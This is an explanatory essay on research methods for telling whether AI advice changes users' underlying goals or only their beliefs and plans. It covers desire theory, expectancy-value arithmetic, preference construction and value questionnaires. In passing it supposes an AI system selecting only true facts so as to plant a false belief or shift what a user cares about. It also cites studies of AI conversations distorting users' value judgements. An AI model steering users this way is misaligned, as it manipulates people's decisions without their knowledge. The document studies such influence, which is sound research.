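# Measuring whether AI advice changes users' goals or only their plans

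## What it means for advice to change a goal rather than a plan

People now bring ordinary decisions to large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the answers can change what they decide. A person may choose differently because they learned something about how to get what they already wanted, or because they came to want something else. The choice alone doesn't show which happened. Telling the two apart requires a distinction that philosophers drew long before computers existed, along with experimental methods from psychology and political science.

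*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) opens with a woman who has been offered a better-paid job in another city, but whose partner would rather stay where they live. She asks an AI system what she should consider. It sets out considerations on both sides and leaves the choice to her. (Participants were also given a fuller version, from a real Reddit post, in which the partner likes the city but dislikes his job.) If she meant to refuse the offer before the conversation and accepts it afterwards, what changed in between?

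She may have learned from the conversation that her partner could easily get a job in the other city, perhaps one he would dislike less. In that case, her belief about what the move would do to him has changed, but she cares about her career and about him exactly as much as she did that morning.

She may have come to care more about her career, even though she learned nothing new about the city or her partner that made a difference. Her career still matters more to her a month later, when she has to decide whether to take on weekend work.

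Or her career may just have been more on her mind. Rahman and colleagues point out that an exchange can look balanced and still dwell on one side. If most of it was about salary and seniority, she decided while thinking more about those than about her partner's attachment to the place. By the next morning she weighs her career against that attachment as she always did, but she has already said yes.

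### Ends, means and plans

An end, or a goal in the strict sense, is something a person wants for its own sake. A means-end belief is a belief about what an action or policy will lead to. A plan is what a person chooses to do, given their ends and means-end beliefs. In the job-offer case, her partner's happiness is presumably one of her ends, "if we move he will be out of work" is a means-end belief, and refusing the offer was her plan. If she stopped believing that he would be out of work, she might drop the plan but still want him to be happy.

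Plans depend on goals and on beliefs about how to achieve them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a person who wants one thing for its own sake, and concludes that a second thing would make it more likely, comes to want the second thing too. How strongly she wants it depends on how much she wants the first and how useful she thinks the second is. So her desire for the second thing can grow or shrink without any change in what she wants for its own sake, if she revises her view of how useful it is.

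In everyday speech, people also use "goal" for means, and money is the standard example. The University of Hong Kong's *Intrinsic values* says that money has no value once it stops being a means of getting something else. A woman who plans to move for a higher salary may stop aiming at it if she learns that rents in the new city would use up the whole raise. She has dropped a goal in the everyday sense, but her ends, whatever the salary was going to pay for, have not changed. Someone who asked her before and after whether a higher salary was one of her goals would record a change and could easily mistake it for a change in her ends.

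Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, draw the same distinction between instrumental goals, which are means, and terminal goals, which are ends in themselves. They add that people with different philosophies will draw it differently. A hedonist's terminal goal may be happiness, while a follower of duty-based ethics may treat acting in accordance with a moral law as an end in itself. This complicates questionnaire design, because nobody can settle in advance which items on the list are ends for each respondent.

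The distinction is harder to apply when people want something both for its own sake and as a means to something else, as they often do. The Stanford entry gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. Most people surely want their careers in both ways. If the woman in the example became convinced that seniority brings no security, her desire for seniority should weaken but not disappear, and what remained would be her desire for seniority for its own sake.

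Another kind of want is neither for an end in itself nor for a means to an end. She might want to be a considerate partner, and want to stay put because she sees staying as an instance of being considerate, not as a cause of it. The encyclopedia calls this a realizer desire. Advice could persuade her that a considerate partner would be frank about her ambitions and let him have his say. Her plan would then change, although she had learned nothing about consequences and still wanted to be considerate. A researcher who allowed only for changed beliefs about consequences and changed ends would probably misclassify her as a case of changed ends.

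Researchers can also ask about attitudes and value priorities. An attitude is how far a person favours or opposes a particular option, policy or statement, such as this job offer. Her attitude to the offer depends on both her ends and her means-end beliefs, so a change in attitude does not show which of them changed. A value priority is the importance a person gives to one broad value relative to others. Rahman and colleagues take values to be goals that hold across situations, and they use a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz that arranges nineteen values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. One division across the circle separates values that concern a person's own interests from those that concern relations with other people, which is roughly the conflict in the job-offer case. Because priorities are relative, someone who rates every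 value 5 out of 6 has the same priorities as someone who rates them all 3.

### Wanting something more, or thinking of it more

Advice that merely brings a person's career to mind needs its own category. Philosophers distinguish standing desires, which a person has even when they aren't affecting thought, feeling or action, from occurrent desires, which currently are. Somebody can want new skates for two or three months and think of them only now and then. A conversation about skates would make that desire occurrent without creating or strengthening it.

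A desire can also affect action more at some times than at others while its strength stays the same. The Stanford entry gives the example of a parent who may be readier to act for a child's welfare when wide awake than when very sleepy, yet it seems wrong to conclude that sleepy parents want their children's welfare less. Rahman and colleagues rely on a similar distinction in psychology between a person's broad ordering of values, which changes slowly over years, and the values active during a particular judgement, which vary with context and best predict the choice.

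Not every theory of desire allows for this. The most widely held kind suggests that a desire's strength is its power over action. On that view, a desire that temporarily gains influence has temporarily become stronger, and the case of the sleepy parent is hard to explain. Some philosophers go further and hold that only occurrent desires are real desires. Experiments will not settle that dispute, but researchers can test whether a shift lasts and whether it appears in decisions unrelated to the conversation. A shift that does both is a good candidate for a changed goal, while one that has gone by the next task looks like a temporary change of emphasis, whichever theory of desire is correct.

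### Why it matters which one changed

The classic source for this distinction is *Of the influencing motives of the will*, by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Hume writes that he may want a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, but "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases." Likewise, he becomes indifferent to an action he wills only as a means once he discovers that it will not produce the intended effect. But on his view, reason can neither justify nor condemn an end if the person's desire for it rests on no false belief and they have not chosen useless means to it.

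An adviser who tells the woman that her partner could find work can defend the advice because it is true and serves goals she already had. An adviser who makes her care more about her career has no such defence. Her earlier goals cannot justify the change, since they are what changed, and appealing to her new goals would be circular. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In these terms, correcting people's beliefs helps them achieve their goals, while changing what they care about affects which goals they set.

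A change of ends is not always a harm. People change what they care about after talking to friends, and many are glad of it. The philosopher Michael Smith, whose view the Stanford entry discusses, thinks that people can reason their way to new ends. On his view, someone who believes that she would want to give money to poor countries if she were rational will tend to start wanting it for its own sake. The labelling scheme in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, does not count a case as distortion of someone's value judgements if the person reflects on the AI system's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view authentically represents their values, even if their position changed. Nor does it count conversations that help people articulate values they already held.

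So a change in ends needs a different kind of justification, based on how the change came about and whether the person endorses it. Whether the new ends feel authentic is a weak test, because a person whose priorities a skilful adviser had shifted might well feel that the new ones were truly hers. Allowing for values the person already held also makes change harder to measure, because someone who discovers during a conversation that her career always mattered to her will give a different answer afterwards even though her ends haven't changed.

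Some evidence suggests that people like having their plans challenged on the basis of their own values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants seeking advice on dilemmas favoured an adviser that reasoned from their values but recommended a decision other than the one those values seemed to support. The researchers recorded only which adviser participants chose, so this does not show that anyone reconsidered a decision.

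A temporary change of emphasis raises a different worry. Nobody told the woman anything false, and her goals haven't changed. But she acted on a way of weighing the considerations that lasted only about an hour, and she may have done something hard to reverse, such as signing a lease.

Whether an adviser's statements are true doesn't determine whether they change a person's beliefs or her ends. Suppose the AI system mentions only true things. It might report the vacancies in her partner's field but leave out that nearly all of them are temporary, so that she ends up with a false belief about what moving would lead to. Or it might tell her about one person after another who turned down a promotion and regretted it, so that she comes to care more about advancing in her career. In both cases, the selection of facts caused the change. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given selection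 changes people's beliefs or their ends.

### The vocabulary of experiments

A few research terms come up in almost every study of this subject, and the experiment by Rahman and colleagues illustrates most of them.

In random assignment, chance decides who gets the advice. Without it, people who go to an AI system about a job offer may already be keener to move than people who do not, and that existing difference would look like an effect of the advice. Rahman and colleagues assigned 200 adults in the United States at random to four groups of 50. Three groups talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about someone else's dilemma.

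The fourth was the comparison condition, which is what some participants get instead of the AI advice under study. Here they read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. The result therefore shows what a conversation adds to reading such a text, not what AI advice does compared with no advice.

With before-and-after measurement, researchers ask the same kind of question at both points and look at the change. Because people's answers drift for all sorts of reasons, they then subtract the change in the comparison group:

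$$\text{effect} = (\text{advised}_{\text{after}} - \text{advised}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{comparison}_{\text{after}} - \text{comparison}_{\text{before}})$$

If people who received advice rate their career 0.5 points more important than before, and people who received none rate theirs 0.1 points more important, the estimated effect of the advice is 0.4 points.

For yes-or-no outcomes researchers usually report a percentage-point effect, which is one percentage minus another. If 50% of advised people accept a job offer and 40% of the others do, the effect is 10 percentage points. (It is also a 25% increase, which sounds a good deal more impressive and describes the same result.)

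Questionnaire scales differ in length, so their points cannot be compared directly. A standardised effect size makes results comparable by dividing the difference between groups by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals differ from the average. The most common version, Cohen's *d*, uses the standard deviation within the two groups being compared. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 puts the average advised person above about 69% of the comparison group. Rahman and colleagues used a similar measure, Glass's *d*, which they calculated with the standard deviation across all participants before anyone had used an AI system. In the ChatGPT group, the balance between personal and social values shifted by 0.43 points relative to the comparison group. Dividing that by the standard deviation of 0.84 points gives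 a *d* of 0.51.

A confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The method used to build a 95% interval would capture the true effect in 95% of repetitions of the study. The interval's width depends heavily on the number of people. In the job-offer example, where the effect is 10 percentage points, the interval with 100 people in each group runs from about −4 to 24, so the advice might have done nothing or even put people off. With 1,000 in each group, it runs from about 6 to 14. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove there was no effect, so Rahman and colleagues report next to each null result the smallest effect their study had a good chance of detecting.

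Preregistration means that researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data. This is important when the outcome is a person's values, because researchers can test many different values. At the usual statistical threshold, a test will show an effect one time in twenty when there is none. A team that separately tested all nineteen of Schwartz's values, on advice that had no effect, should therefore expect about one of them to appear to change.

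## Why a changed choice does not show which of the two has changed

The woman's switch from refusing the job offer to accepting it has at least two possible explanations. A standard model of attitudes in psychology shows why they are hard to tell apart, because it specifies how beliefs and priorities combine.

### Attitude as a weighted sum

The social psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen developed the expectancy-value model in the 1970s. In the summary given by AURA Lab's *Expectancy Value Theory*, a person holds a handful of beliefs about an action, and each belief has a strength. Multiply each strength by how good or bad the person considers the thing believed, add up the products, and the total is the attitude. UCLA's *Value Expectancy Theory* (2004), a set of lecture slides, describes the second ingredient as the importance of the consequences. A version built on importance is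 more convenient here:

$$A = \sum_i w_i b_i$$

The believed outcome, *b*, is what the person thinks the option would do to something she cares about, from −10 for a severe setback to +10 for a great gain. The importance weight, *w*, is how much that outcome counts in her judgement, and the weights add up to 1. *A* is her attitude to the option. If it is above zero she accepts, and if it is below zero she refuses. (Fishbein and Ajzen put a good-or-bad evaluation where *w* stands and the strength of the belief where *b* stands. The algebra below works either way.)

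Say the woman considers only her career and her relationship, and gives each a weight of 0.5. She thinks the move would help her career (+4) but harm her relationship more (−6). Her attitude toward the move is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−6) = −1, so she intends to refuse.

Now the AI system tells her that her partner could find work in the new city, and she revises the −6 to −2. Her attitude becomes 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−2) = +1, and she accepts. Alternatively, her beliefs stay the same, but she comes to give her career a weight of 0.7 and her relationship 0.3. Her attitude is then 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−6) = +1, and she accepts.

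Her choice and her attitude toward the offer are the same in both cases. Asking her to rate the offer on a scale, as many persuasion studies do, would therefore not distinguish the cases any better than observing her choice.

Many other combinations of beliefs and weights would also change her choice. If her weights stay equal, she accepts once she puts the harm to the relationship below 4. If her beliefs stay the same, she accepts once her career's weight passes 0.6. Smaller changes to both can also be enough. Suppose she now puts the harm at 4.5 and gives her career a weight of 0.55. The new belief alone would leave her at −0.25 and the new weights alone at −0.5, so she would still refuse. Together they bring her to +0.175 and she accepts, so the question of which one changed her mind has no answer.

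A higher weight on her career doesn't necessarily mean her goals have changed, either. The formula uses the weights she applies while deciding, and she may just be thinking about her career more.

### Dividing up the change

With measurements of both *w* and *b*, before and after, a researcher can divide the change in attitude into parts. Write Δ for the change in a quantity. The new attitude is the sum of (*w* + Δ*w*)(*b* + Δ*b*). Multiply out the brackets, subtract the old attitude, and what remains is

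$$\Delta A = \sum_i w_i\,\Delta b_i + \sum_i b_i\,\Delta w_i + \sum_i \Delta w_i\,\Delta b_i$$

This decomposition is exact for changes of any size. The first term is the change the new beliefs would have caused under the old weights, and the second is the change the new weights would have caused under the old beliefs. The third is the sum of the products of the changes in beliefs and the changes in weights.

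| What changed | Belief term | Weight term | Product term | Change in attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship belief, −6 to −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weights, 0.5/0.5 to 0.7/0.3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | −0.8 | 3.2 |

When both change, the attitude rises by 3.2, not 4. The belief term multiplies the good news about her partner by the relationship's old weight of 0.5, which gives 2 points. At her new weight of 0.3, the same news adds only 1.2. The same gap of 0.8 appears if the weight term is recalculated instead, because that term uses her old rating of −6 for the outcome that lost weight, and she now rates it at −2.

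The arithmetic doesn't settle whether to subtract the 0.8 from the beliefs' share or the weights' share. Subtracting it from the beliefs' share leaves 1.2 points for the beliefs and 2 for the weights, and subtracting it from the weights' share swaps the figures. Splitting it evenly gives 1.6 each, which is sensible for reporting results but only a convention. The product term belongs to neither cause alone because it would be zero if either change had not happened. It can also be positive, for instance if she learns that the job is better for her career than she thought and also comes to care more about her career.

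None of this can be done from the choice alone, because the choice shows only whether *A* is above or below zero. Questionnaires can measure *w* and *b* separately, and some experiments hold one of them fixed, which removes the product term.

### Fairness or fear of rejection

The problem doesn't depend on this formula. Economists face it whenever they infer what people want from what they choose under uncertainty. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the proposal. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness.

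Manski imagines two kinds of proposer. A selfish one wants as much money as possible. A fair-minded one cares equally about both players' payoffs, and tries to make the product of the two as large as he can. Either may hold any of three expectations about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. With $10 to divide, their best offers are:

| Chance of acceptance, as the proposer sees it | Selfish proposer offers | Fair-minded proposer offers |
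|---|---|---|
| 50% for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% at $5 | $2.50 | $5 |
| 0% for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% at $5 | $5 | $5 |
| 0% for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% at $10 | $5 | $6.67 |

Four of the six types offer an even split, and two of those four are selfish. In the bottom row, for example, a selfish proposer who offers $5 has a 50% chance of keeping $5, worth $2.50 on average. Offering $4 would give him a 40% chance of keeping $6, worth $2.40 on average.

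With an adviser added, this game raises the same problem as the job offer. A selfish proposer with the expectations in the top row offers $2.50. If an AI system convinces him that other players usually reject low offers, he moves down a row and offers $5. If it instead makes him care about the other player, he moves across a column and also offers $5. In either case, an observer who saw only the offers might well report that the conversation had made him fairer.

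Researchers who have no data on people's beliefs have to assume what those beliefs are, and a wrong assumption can lead to a wrong conclusion about what people want. Manski gives an example from research on why young people go to college. Suppose they ignore their own ability when they estimate what a degree would earn them, but the researcher assumes they take it into account. The researcher may then conclude from their choices that they don't care about earnings. Economists most often assume that people's expectations are correct, which Manski finds implausible because labour economists themselves disagree about what a degree is worth. In the job-offer case, a researcher who assumed that the woman had been right about her partner's prospects all along would have to attribute her changed choice to a change in her priorities.

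Manski's remedy is to ask people what they expect, as a percentage chance, and to analyse the answers together with their choices. The expectations needn't be accurate. Working Americans surveyed in 1994 put their chance of a burglary in the next year at about 16%, while fewer than 5% of a similar sample a year later reported one. The 16% is the useful figure for explaining why somebody bought an alarm. Researchers must assume that the answers faithfully describe what people believe. Manski adds that even with good data on expectations, researchers still need untestable assumptions about how preferences vary across the population.

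### Any goal fits any behaviour

Manski's proposers all choose whatever best serves their preferences, given their expectations. Real people forget things, misjudge odds and put off decisions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer about someone's goals without knowing how rational that person is. They are concerned with AI systems that try to learn what humans want by watching them, but their result applies to any observer.

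They describe a person by two components. The reward function, *R*, scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The planner, *p*, turns those wants into behaviour and includes everything that can go wrong on the way, such as biases and false beliefs. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π, and looks for a planner and reward function that would produce it, *p*(*R*) = π.

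Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is one line long, because a planner can be defined to produce that behaviour whatever the reward function is. So the woman's acceptance of the job is compatible with her wanting a career, wanting nothing or wanting to be miserable. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation.

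Most of these explanations are absurd, but preferring the simplest one does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the pair, and on this measure some of the absurd explanations are very simple. One is that she wants nothing and simply behaves this way. Another is that at every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing, and always succeeds. Both need little more than a description of her behaviour. Reversing both the goals and the planning in a sensible account also gives an account of about the same length, in which she wants the opposite of everything and is consistently bad at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any reasonable programming language. They conjecture that the sensible account is longer than the first two, because a full description of human bias would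 need a lot of detail.

The ambiguity also arises in less absurd cases, such as a poker hand. Alice holds cards that only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The second explanation reverses both her goal and her belief about who will win, so it leads to the same call.

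In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider behaviour that an AI system has altered. Applied to the job offer, this means the woman refuses if she doesn't talk to the system and accepts if she does. On one reading, she is rational throughout and wants to stay if nobody advises her and to go if the system does. On another, she wanted to stay all along, and the system pushed her into acting against her own goal. On a third, the system took over her planning and by coincidence steered her to what she wanted. All three readings fit everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it very unlikely that anyone's true goals depend on advice in the way the first reading requires, but they don't claim to have inferred this from the behaviour.

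Armstrong and Mindermann think it would help to add what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation can't supply these, but people constantly judge one another's motives and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions. In practice, one would find out what Alice wants by watching how she plays when she knows what Bob is holding. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but note that this method already relies on a great many normative assumptions.

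I think most experimenters would say that people who study advice should worry about this less than the theorem suggests, because every experimenter starts with some assumptions.

They assume that people mostly choose what they think will serve their goals and mostly say what they believe. But filling in a questionnaire is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it. Mathematically, a person who ticks "very important" next to her relationship could want anything. A study of advice therefore has to state and defend Manski's assumption that answers describe real expectations, along with a similar assumption for answers about goals.

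### Whether there are settled goals to change

We have assumed so far that the woman had definite weights before the conversation, even if nobody could see them. A large body of research casts doubt on that. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, argues that people often construct their preferences while answering a question about them, so different ways of asking produce different preferences. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in a later collection also called *The Construction of Preference*, ask whether we know what we want or must sometimes work it out on the spot from whatever cues are available. If preferences are constructed this way, the woman may have had no weights for an AI system to shift until somebody asked her about them.

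The best-known evidence comes from gambles, including an experiment in a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. But when players named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer one priced the other one higher. Slovic explains that people give more weight to the amounts of money in a bet when they price it than when they choose. Economists who suspected a flaw in the experiments tried hard to make the effect disappear, and succeeded only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

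In another experiment, participants compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. Lives counted for much more when people chose than when they matched figures. An AI system that asks the woman "which would you pick?" might likewise draw out different importance weights from one that asks how big a raise would make up for the move, without changing what she cares about.

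Making a decision can change how much weight people give to different features, even when nobody advises them. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) gave 28 students a choice between two imaginary jobs, one with better pay and holidays, the other with a shorter commute and a private office. The students rated the desirability and importance of these features before seeing the offers, just after choosing and a week later. Importance ratings for the features on which their chosen job was worse fell from 5.7 to 4.57 on a scale from 0 to 8. Desirability ratings also moved in favour of the chosen job. In a second experiment, with 82 students, similar shifts in desirability faded within about fifteen minutes in three of the four groups.

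Simon and colleagues conclude that such shifts are temporary. Their evidence is good for desirability, which returned to its starting level within a week, but weaker for importance. The features that had lost importance were rated 4.75 a week later, much closer to their rating on the day of the decision than to the original 5.7. Both results are tentative because the study had so few students and no real job was at stake.

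The experiment also complicates the decomposition. In earlier studies by the same group, most of the shift came before people committed themselves, as they started to lean one way. Suppose the woman learns that her partner could find work, starts leaning towards the job, and finds that her career has begun to seem more important. The formula would attribute part of her change of mind to the new weights, even though a new fact started the whole process, because it separates the changes without identifying their cause.

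### What survives of the objection

One reply is that answers about bets and road programmes are a poor guide to how people rank their broad values. Rahman and colleagues adopt the view that this ranking changes only over years. Someone who has put family ahead of achievement for a decade doesn't invent that ranking when a researcher hands her a questionnaire. The job experiments offer similar evidence on a smaller scale, since the students' choices generally agreed with the preferences they had stated beforehand, and deciding exaggerated those preferences without reversing them.

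Still, a stable ordering of broad values doesn't determine how much a shorter commute is worth, or how far a partner's reluctance should count against a promotion. Slovic lists job and career choices among the decisions in which people construct their preferences. He also quotes a psychologist who thinks that people have many goals with no common measure. On that view, the woman does care about her career and her partner but has no ready-made rate for trading one against the other, so the weights of 0.5 and 0.5 are partly a product of the question.

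If a question's wording affects everyone's answers in the same way, before and after and with or without advice, subtracting one group's change from the other's removes that effect, but it doesn't remove any effect the conversation has on how people approach the question. A single measurement is therefore not enough to call a shift a changed goal. The shift should appear in both choices and ratings, last over time, and carry over to unrelated decisions.

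The American philosopher John Dewey raised a different doubt. He held that people revise their ends and means together, because they find out what they want partly by learning what it takes to get it. The woman might discover that senior people in her field travel every week, and then think less of this job and also care less about seniority itself. The change in her belief would have caused a change in the weight she gives to seniority.

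If Dewey is right, many cases will involve both kinds of change, and the product term will seldom be zero. Researchers should then measure how much of each change happened instead of sorting people into those who learned something and those who changed their goals. The two changes remain distinct even when one leads to the other. If the woman found out next month that she was wrong about the travelling, her old ambition might or might not come back.

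## Choosing a measure of people's goals and beliefs

To find out how much of the woman's change of mind came from new weights and how much from new beliefs, a researcher has to measure both. Psychologists, economists and market researchers have each developed instruments for this, but most of these instruments measure a mixture of goals and beliefs, in different proportions.

| Instrument | What the participant does | What comes out | What it measures |
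|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait questionnaire | Says how much she resembles each of 57 described people | A score for each of 19 values | Broad ends, with some means mixed in |
| Ranking task | Puts a list of values in order | A rank for each value | Relative priority |
| Trade-off task | Chooses repeatedly between options that differ in several features | A rate of exchange, such as dollars per evening at home | Importance weights, plus any beliefs she reads into the features |
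| Laddering interview | Answers "why does that matter to you?" until she has no further reason | A chain of reasons, and counts of each link across people | Which things she wants as means and which as ends |
| Single rating | Rates one policy, action or statement | One score | Attitude, so a mixture |
| Real choice | Gives up money or time | An amount | Her plan, so a mixture |
| Expectation question | States a percentage chance | A probability | A means-end belief |

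### Portraits of other people

The best-known of these is Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, now revised as the PVQ-RR. Each of its 57 items describes a person in one sentence. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* gives the example "It is important to her to care for nature." The respondent rates how much that person is like her, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Three items measure each of the nineteen values, and their average is the respondent's raw score for that value.

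In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) explain why the questionnaire measures values without mentioning them. Many people have never put their values into words, so it describes another person's goal and asks the respondent how much that person is like her. The comparison starts from the other person because a goal is all the respondent knows about that person. If she started from herself, she might think of traits unrelated to goals. Four of the six answers express similarity and only two express dissimilarity. People tend to think it is good to consider values important, so the scale needs finer steps at the similar end.

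Researchers usually combine the nineteen values into four groups. On the circle, self-enhancement (achievement and power) is opposite self-transcendence (care for people one is close to, for people in general and for nature). Openness to change (independence and novelty) is opposite conservation (security, tradition and conformity). Neighbouring values blend into one another, and three values (hedonism, humility and concern for one's public image) sit on the borders between groups.

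The groups of values make a better outcome measure than single values. Among 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, Schwartz and Cieciuch found that the questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of cultural groups, meaning that the three portraits for a value drew similar answers. Their usual statistic for this, Cronbach's alpha, has a maximum of 1, and they accepted anything above 0.60 for a single value. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* reports alphas from 0.43 to 0.83 for Chinese respondents. A study could easily miss small changes in one value measured with three items.

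Researchers can also use the circle to check whether a measured change in priorities is real. If advice raised the priority of achievement, then the neighbouring value, power, should tend to rise too, and the values on the opposite side of the circle should fall. A jump in achievement alone looks more like a reaction to the wording of one portrait.

Scores for such broad goals come closer to measuring ends than most scores do. But one of the nineteen is power through control of material and social resources, and many people want resources for what they can buy. If an AI system convinced the woman that money brings little security, her score on that value might drop without any change in her ends. The questionnaire is also too broad to capture how much her partner's reluctance counts against a promotion, so an unchanged score does not show that she still weighs the considerations in this decision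 the same way.

A PVQ-RR score taken minutes after a conversation may show only a temporary change of emphasis. In *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, a review of 25 experiments, Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022) point out that people questioned straight after an event will probably rate the values it brought to mind higher than they otherwise would.

### Centring

Some people give high ratings to everything. To compare priorities, researchers subtract a person's average rating across all items from her score on each value, which they call centring:

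$$c_v = r_v - \bar{r}$$

Here *r* is the raw score for a value, *r̄* is her average across all the items, and *c* is the centred score. A positive *c* means the value matters more to her than her values do on average.

Centred scores are easy to misread. Suppose a short questionnaire covers only four values, and the woman fills it in before and after talking to an AI system. Only her rating of achievement changes:

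| Value | Raw, before | Raw, after | Centred, before | Centred, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 3 | 5 | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| Stimulation | 3 | 3 | −0.75 | −1.25 |
| Security | 4 | 4 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Care for people close to her | 5 | 5 | +1.25 | +0.75 |

Her average has risen from 3.75 to 4.25, so the centred score for every value she rated the same as before has dropped by half a point. A centred score also falls when the raw score rises by less than the average.

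The drop is real if the claim is about relative priority. Care for people close to her used to be her clear first priority and now shares first place with achievement. But it would be false to claim that the AI system made her care less about her partner. Rahman and colleagues had to make this distinction in their results, where centred self-transcendence fell after AI conversations while the raw ratings hardly changed.

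Centring can also hide a change. If a conversation made a user care more about every value by the same amount, her raw scores would rise but her centred scores would stay the same. Researchers should therefore publish both raw and centred scores, along with the change in the average. The pattern across values can also help distinguish an effect of centring from a real conflict between values. When one value rises, centring lowers all the unchanged values equally, whereas a real conflict should mainly lower values on the opposite side of the circle.

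### Ranks and rates of exchange

A ranking gives relative priorities without any centring. The social psychologist Milton Rokeach devised the classic version in the 1970s. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* describes how participants rank 18 terminal values (ultimate goals) and, separately, 18 instrumental values (ways of behaving that serve those goals).

A study of advice needs to separate each participant's ends from her means. Rokeach's two lists do this only roughly, because he drew the line in the same place for everyone, and some people value a way of behaving, such as honesty, for its own sake. Ranks also don't show how much more a participant cares about one value than another. If a value climbs from tenth place to first, nine others drop one place each, although the participant may care about all nine as much as before. The climb itself may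 reflect only a small change, if the value was already nearly tied for first.

Trade-off tasks recover the distances. In a conjoint or stated-choice experiment, a participant sees pairs of imaginary options, such as two jobs that differ in salary, travel and what happens to her partner, and picks one from each pair. After many pairs, the researcher estimates how much each feature adds to a job's appeal, *V*, usually with a model of this form:

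$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}, \qquad V = \sum_k \beta_k x_k$$

Each *x* is the amount of a feature, and each *β* is how much one unit of that feature contributes to a job's appeal. When two jobs are equally appealing, the chance of choosing each is 50%.

Say *β* is 0.05 for each extra $1,000 of salary and −1 for a year in which her partner is out of work. Dividing 1 by 0.05 gives 20, so it would take $20,000 more in salary to make up for that year. If the second figure moves to −0.6 after the conversation, the rate at which she trades her partner's situation against money has changed, and $12,000 is enough.

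The ratio is a better measure than the separate *β*s. If someone chooses more consistently after a conversation, all her *β*s will be larger, as though she had come to care more about everything. But if 0.05 and −1 both grew by half, to 0.075 and −1.5, the rate of exchange would still be $20,000.

Because the task states what happens to her partner, her own guess about his prospects can't affect her answer. Her other beliefs still may. If she dislikes a long commute because she thinks it would damage her relationship, and the AI system persuades her that it wouldn't, the rate at which she trades commuting for salary will change even though her ends haven't. This is less likely with features closer to her ends, such as evenings spent with her partner. The format also has to stay the same at each measurement, because people in Slovic's road safety experiment gave very different answers when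 they chose between options than when they filled in a matching figure. One person's choices from a few pairs give only rough estimates, so most studies report group averages, but the average change could be zero even if half the group moved one way and half the other.

A much simpler task makes beliefs about consequences nearly irrelevant. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* used a measure of social value orientation in which participants chose nine times among three ways of giving points to themselves and an unknown person. Manski's proposers might have offered half because they feared rejection. Here the other person cannot reject the split, so a generous choice is better evidence of concern for others. However, the task covers only one kind of goal, and how someone treats a stranger may be weak evidence of how they treat a partner.

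### Asking why

All these instruments use a list of goals or features that someone other than the participant wrote. Laddering, which the marketing researchers Thomas Reynolds and Jonathan Gutman set out in the 1980s, lets participants supply their own. An interviewer asks why something the participant prefers matters to her, then asks why her answer matters, and continues until she has no further reasons.

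The woman might say that she wants the higher salary to pay off her debts, that she wants to pay off her debts so she can stop relying on her parents, and that she simply wants to be independent. The last answer may be an end in itself, and the others are means. Researchers sort the answers from many interviews into categories and count how often one leads to another. They don't have to decide in advance which items are ends for which respondent.

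Laddering before and after advice would show where a user's chain of reasons changed. Suppose she wanted a certain salary so that she could pay her debts and become independent. If she drops the salary and now hopes to become independent by renting somewhere cheaper, she has a new plan for the same final goal. If her chain used to end at independence and now ends at being admired, her final goal may have changed. But laddering doesn't measure how much each goal matters, and it forces a single line of reasons on people who want something both for itself and for what it brings. It helps to ask as well whether she would still want the salary if her debts were already paid.

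People may also invent reasons because an interviewer keeps asking for them. Laddering is probably most useful in a preliminary study with different participants, to find out which ends and means the main questionnaire should include.

### Ratings and real choices

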